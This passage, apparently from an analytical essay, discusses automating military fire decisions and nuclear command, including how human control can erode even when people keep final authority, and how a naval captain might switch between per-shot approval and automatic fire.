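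A government that counts the missiles that get through because of human delay, but not the aircraft that automatic fire destroys by mistake, will find automation attractive long before the time for a human decision has run out. People can also lose control less visibly. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns that plans to automate parts of nuclear command could shrink the human role in critical decisions even if people keep the final authority to launch. A president with 20 minutes to decide but only one computer-generated assessment may have less real choice than the available time implies.

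Using automatic fire now needs a separate justification, because a navy can build and test an automatic mode without using it every day, as the US Navy has done with Aegis. The base-case captain could require approval for each shot while the radar aircraft is overhead and switch to automatic fire against Mach 3 missiles if the aircraft is lost. The crew would have to practise the switch, because it would happen during an attack, and the captain would have to decide beforehand whether a failed data link should stop automatic fire or leave it on.
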